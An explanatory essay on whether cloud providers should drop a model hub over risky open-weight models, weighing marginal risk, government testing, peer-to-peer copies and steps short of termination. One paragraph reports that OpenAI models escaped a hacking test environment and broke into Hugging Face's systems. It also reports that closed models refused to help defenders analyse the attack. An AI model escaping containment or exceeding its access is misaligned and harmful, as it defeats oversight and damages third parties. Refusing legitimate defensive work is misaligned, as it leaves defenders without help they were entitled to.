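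The letter is about laws, so it doesn't commit Amazon to keeping any particular file. Many signatories also make money when people run open models. Still, the letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", so a company that had signed it would find it awkward to drop Hugging Face over Kimi K3 without evidence of actual harm.

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary, he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied ever seeking a ban. He doubted that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers, and he wanted safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The letter and Amodei's reply are both about what governments and developers should do, not about when a storage company should cut off a hub. Clear statements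 on that question seem to be rare.

An incident that same month supports the defenders' case. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face said it used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because the leading American closed models couldn't tell a defender from an attacker and refused to process the evidence. So a model that refuses less can have a legitimate and urgent use. One incident can't show that such uses outweigh the harmful ones, but it makes a blanket rule against models without refusals hard to justify.

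### Who could judge the risk

A storage company could run a suspicious chat model and ask it how to make a weapon. The company would learn whether the model answers, but not whether the answer is correct or gives a malicious person information they couldn't find in a library.

Researchers at Stanford and Princeton argued in 2023 that policymakers should judge an open model by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds beyond closed models and web search, rather than by whether misuse is conceivable. For hacking, testers could count how many flaws people manage to exploit with and without the model. Weapons are harder to test, since nobody can safely carry out the last steps and the results may be dangerous to publish. Both tests should also cover a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, because users can remove refusals.

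The case for removing an altered copy of a small, ordinary chat model is weaker if the original stays online, because people can alter it again or find someone who has. Altering a model the size of Kimi K3 takes far more computing power, so removing an altered copy would achieve more.

Government agencies are the most plausible judges of whether a model is dangerous. The executive order of June 2026 tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and one other agency to develop a classified process for testing frontier models. NIST has already assessed an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, and said it might be the strongest available, according to Huxiu's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026). But that assessment covered the model's ability, and a provider deciding whether to cut off a distributor would need to know how dangerous the model is.

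A classified finding would help Amazon little unless the government released at least its conclusion, because Amazon could not explain its decision to the hub or defend it in public. The finding could also come too late. Developers may give the government up to 30 days with a model before release, but this is voluntary, and a Chinese company has little reason to do it. Moonshot did leave 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing the weights on July 27. Testers could have used that time, and a warning before the weights were published would have been far more useful than one afterward.

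Google, Microsoft and Amazon have AI experts who could seriously assess a model. But the companies also sell access to models, so a decision to remove a free competitor would look self-interested even if it was right. An outside finding that applied to both open and closed models would partly solve this.

### Copies and peer-to-peer sharing

People who oppose removal often say that the files will come back. Thompson rejected the same objection to dropping 8chan. He wrote that truly committed users might follow the forum to its new home, but that there is value in requiring that commitment.

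His answer suits LoRAs of real people, since many of their users are casual. It suits weapons-capable models less well, because the users to worry about are determined and may be the least likely to give up.

Such a person could turn to peer-to-peer sharing, in which users send pieces of a file directly to each other. No storage company or CDN can switch this off. It depends on at least one person keeping a complete copy online, and size makes a great difference. Over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second, sending one copy takes:

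- A 151-megabyte LoRA: about 12 seconds
- Kimi K3 at 1.56 terabytes: about 35 hours

A large group shares the work, so the second figure would not stop Kimi K3 from spreading. Moonshot could also offer the weights from its own servers in China.

A very large model needs far more memory than a home graphics card has, so most people would have to rent machines to run it at full size. The company that rents them out knows who is paying and can end the service without touching anyone's weight files. For very large models, ending the rental may therefore be better than cutting off the hub's storage. This would not help with a small LoRA, which runs on an ordinary gaming computer.

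### Steps short of termination

| Step | Who judges the model | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward the complaint | The hub | The best-informed company decides | Does nothing if the hub has already decided to keep the file |
| Remove or lock one file | The provider | Other files stay online | Difficult with shared storage; copies survive |
| Restrict it in one country | That country's courts or legislature | Other countries keep their own rules | Users can get the file from abroad |
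| Set a deadline for the hub to moderate | The hub, under a standard the provider sets | Can change how the hub treats thousands of files | The provider must be ready to end service |

Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told Thompson that Google first forwards a complaint to the customer and reminds it that it agreed to pass the rules on to its users. He said it would not be appropriate, or perhaps even legal, to shut off a whole service because one of its users broke the rules. This approach suits nearly every first complaint about a hub. But *Protect the Stack* points out that if the customer refuses the provider's request, the provider may have no option left except complete removal.

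Removing one file avoids that problem if the provider can find the file. It is the right first step for a plainly illegal model. For a lawful model, the provider would be replacing the hub's judgment with its own. The provider should at least tell the hub which file it removed and why, so that the hub can post a notice and the uploader can object.

Providers disagree about restrictions by country. Kurian said it is extremely hard to build software that behaves differently in each country, and a customer barred from Google's American data centres might use those elsewhere. Smith also preferred one global standard. Prince thought national differences were inevitable and wanted each government to answer for its own rules, so that the strictest country doesn't decide for everyone. Prince's approach suits a LoRA that is illegal in Britain and lawful in Texas. It would be nearly useless against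 a model that helps people attack computers, because the attacker and the victim can be in different countries.

A deadline is the strongest of these steps and the easiest to misuse. Smith said a provider should not call a customer at noon and give it two hours. To set a fair deadline, the provider would name the files or the kind of failure, explain what the customer must do to comply, and allow time for an appeal. If the provider simply dislikes a lawful model, it should change its written policy first. Kurian said Google usually reviews its policy every six to twelve months and by default takes no action on debatable content until the next review.

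The provider can lock a plainly illegal file immediately and still give the hub weeks to improve everything else. It should also leave the hub enough time after the deadline to move to another provider, which could take weeks for a hub as large as Hugging Face.
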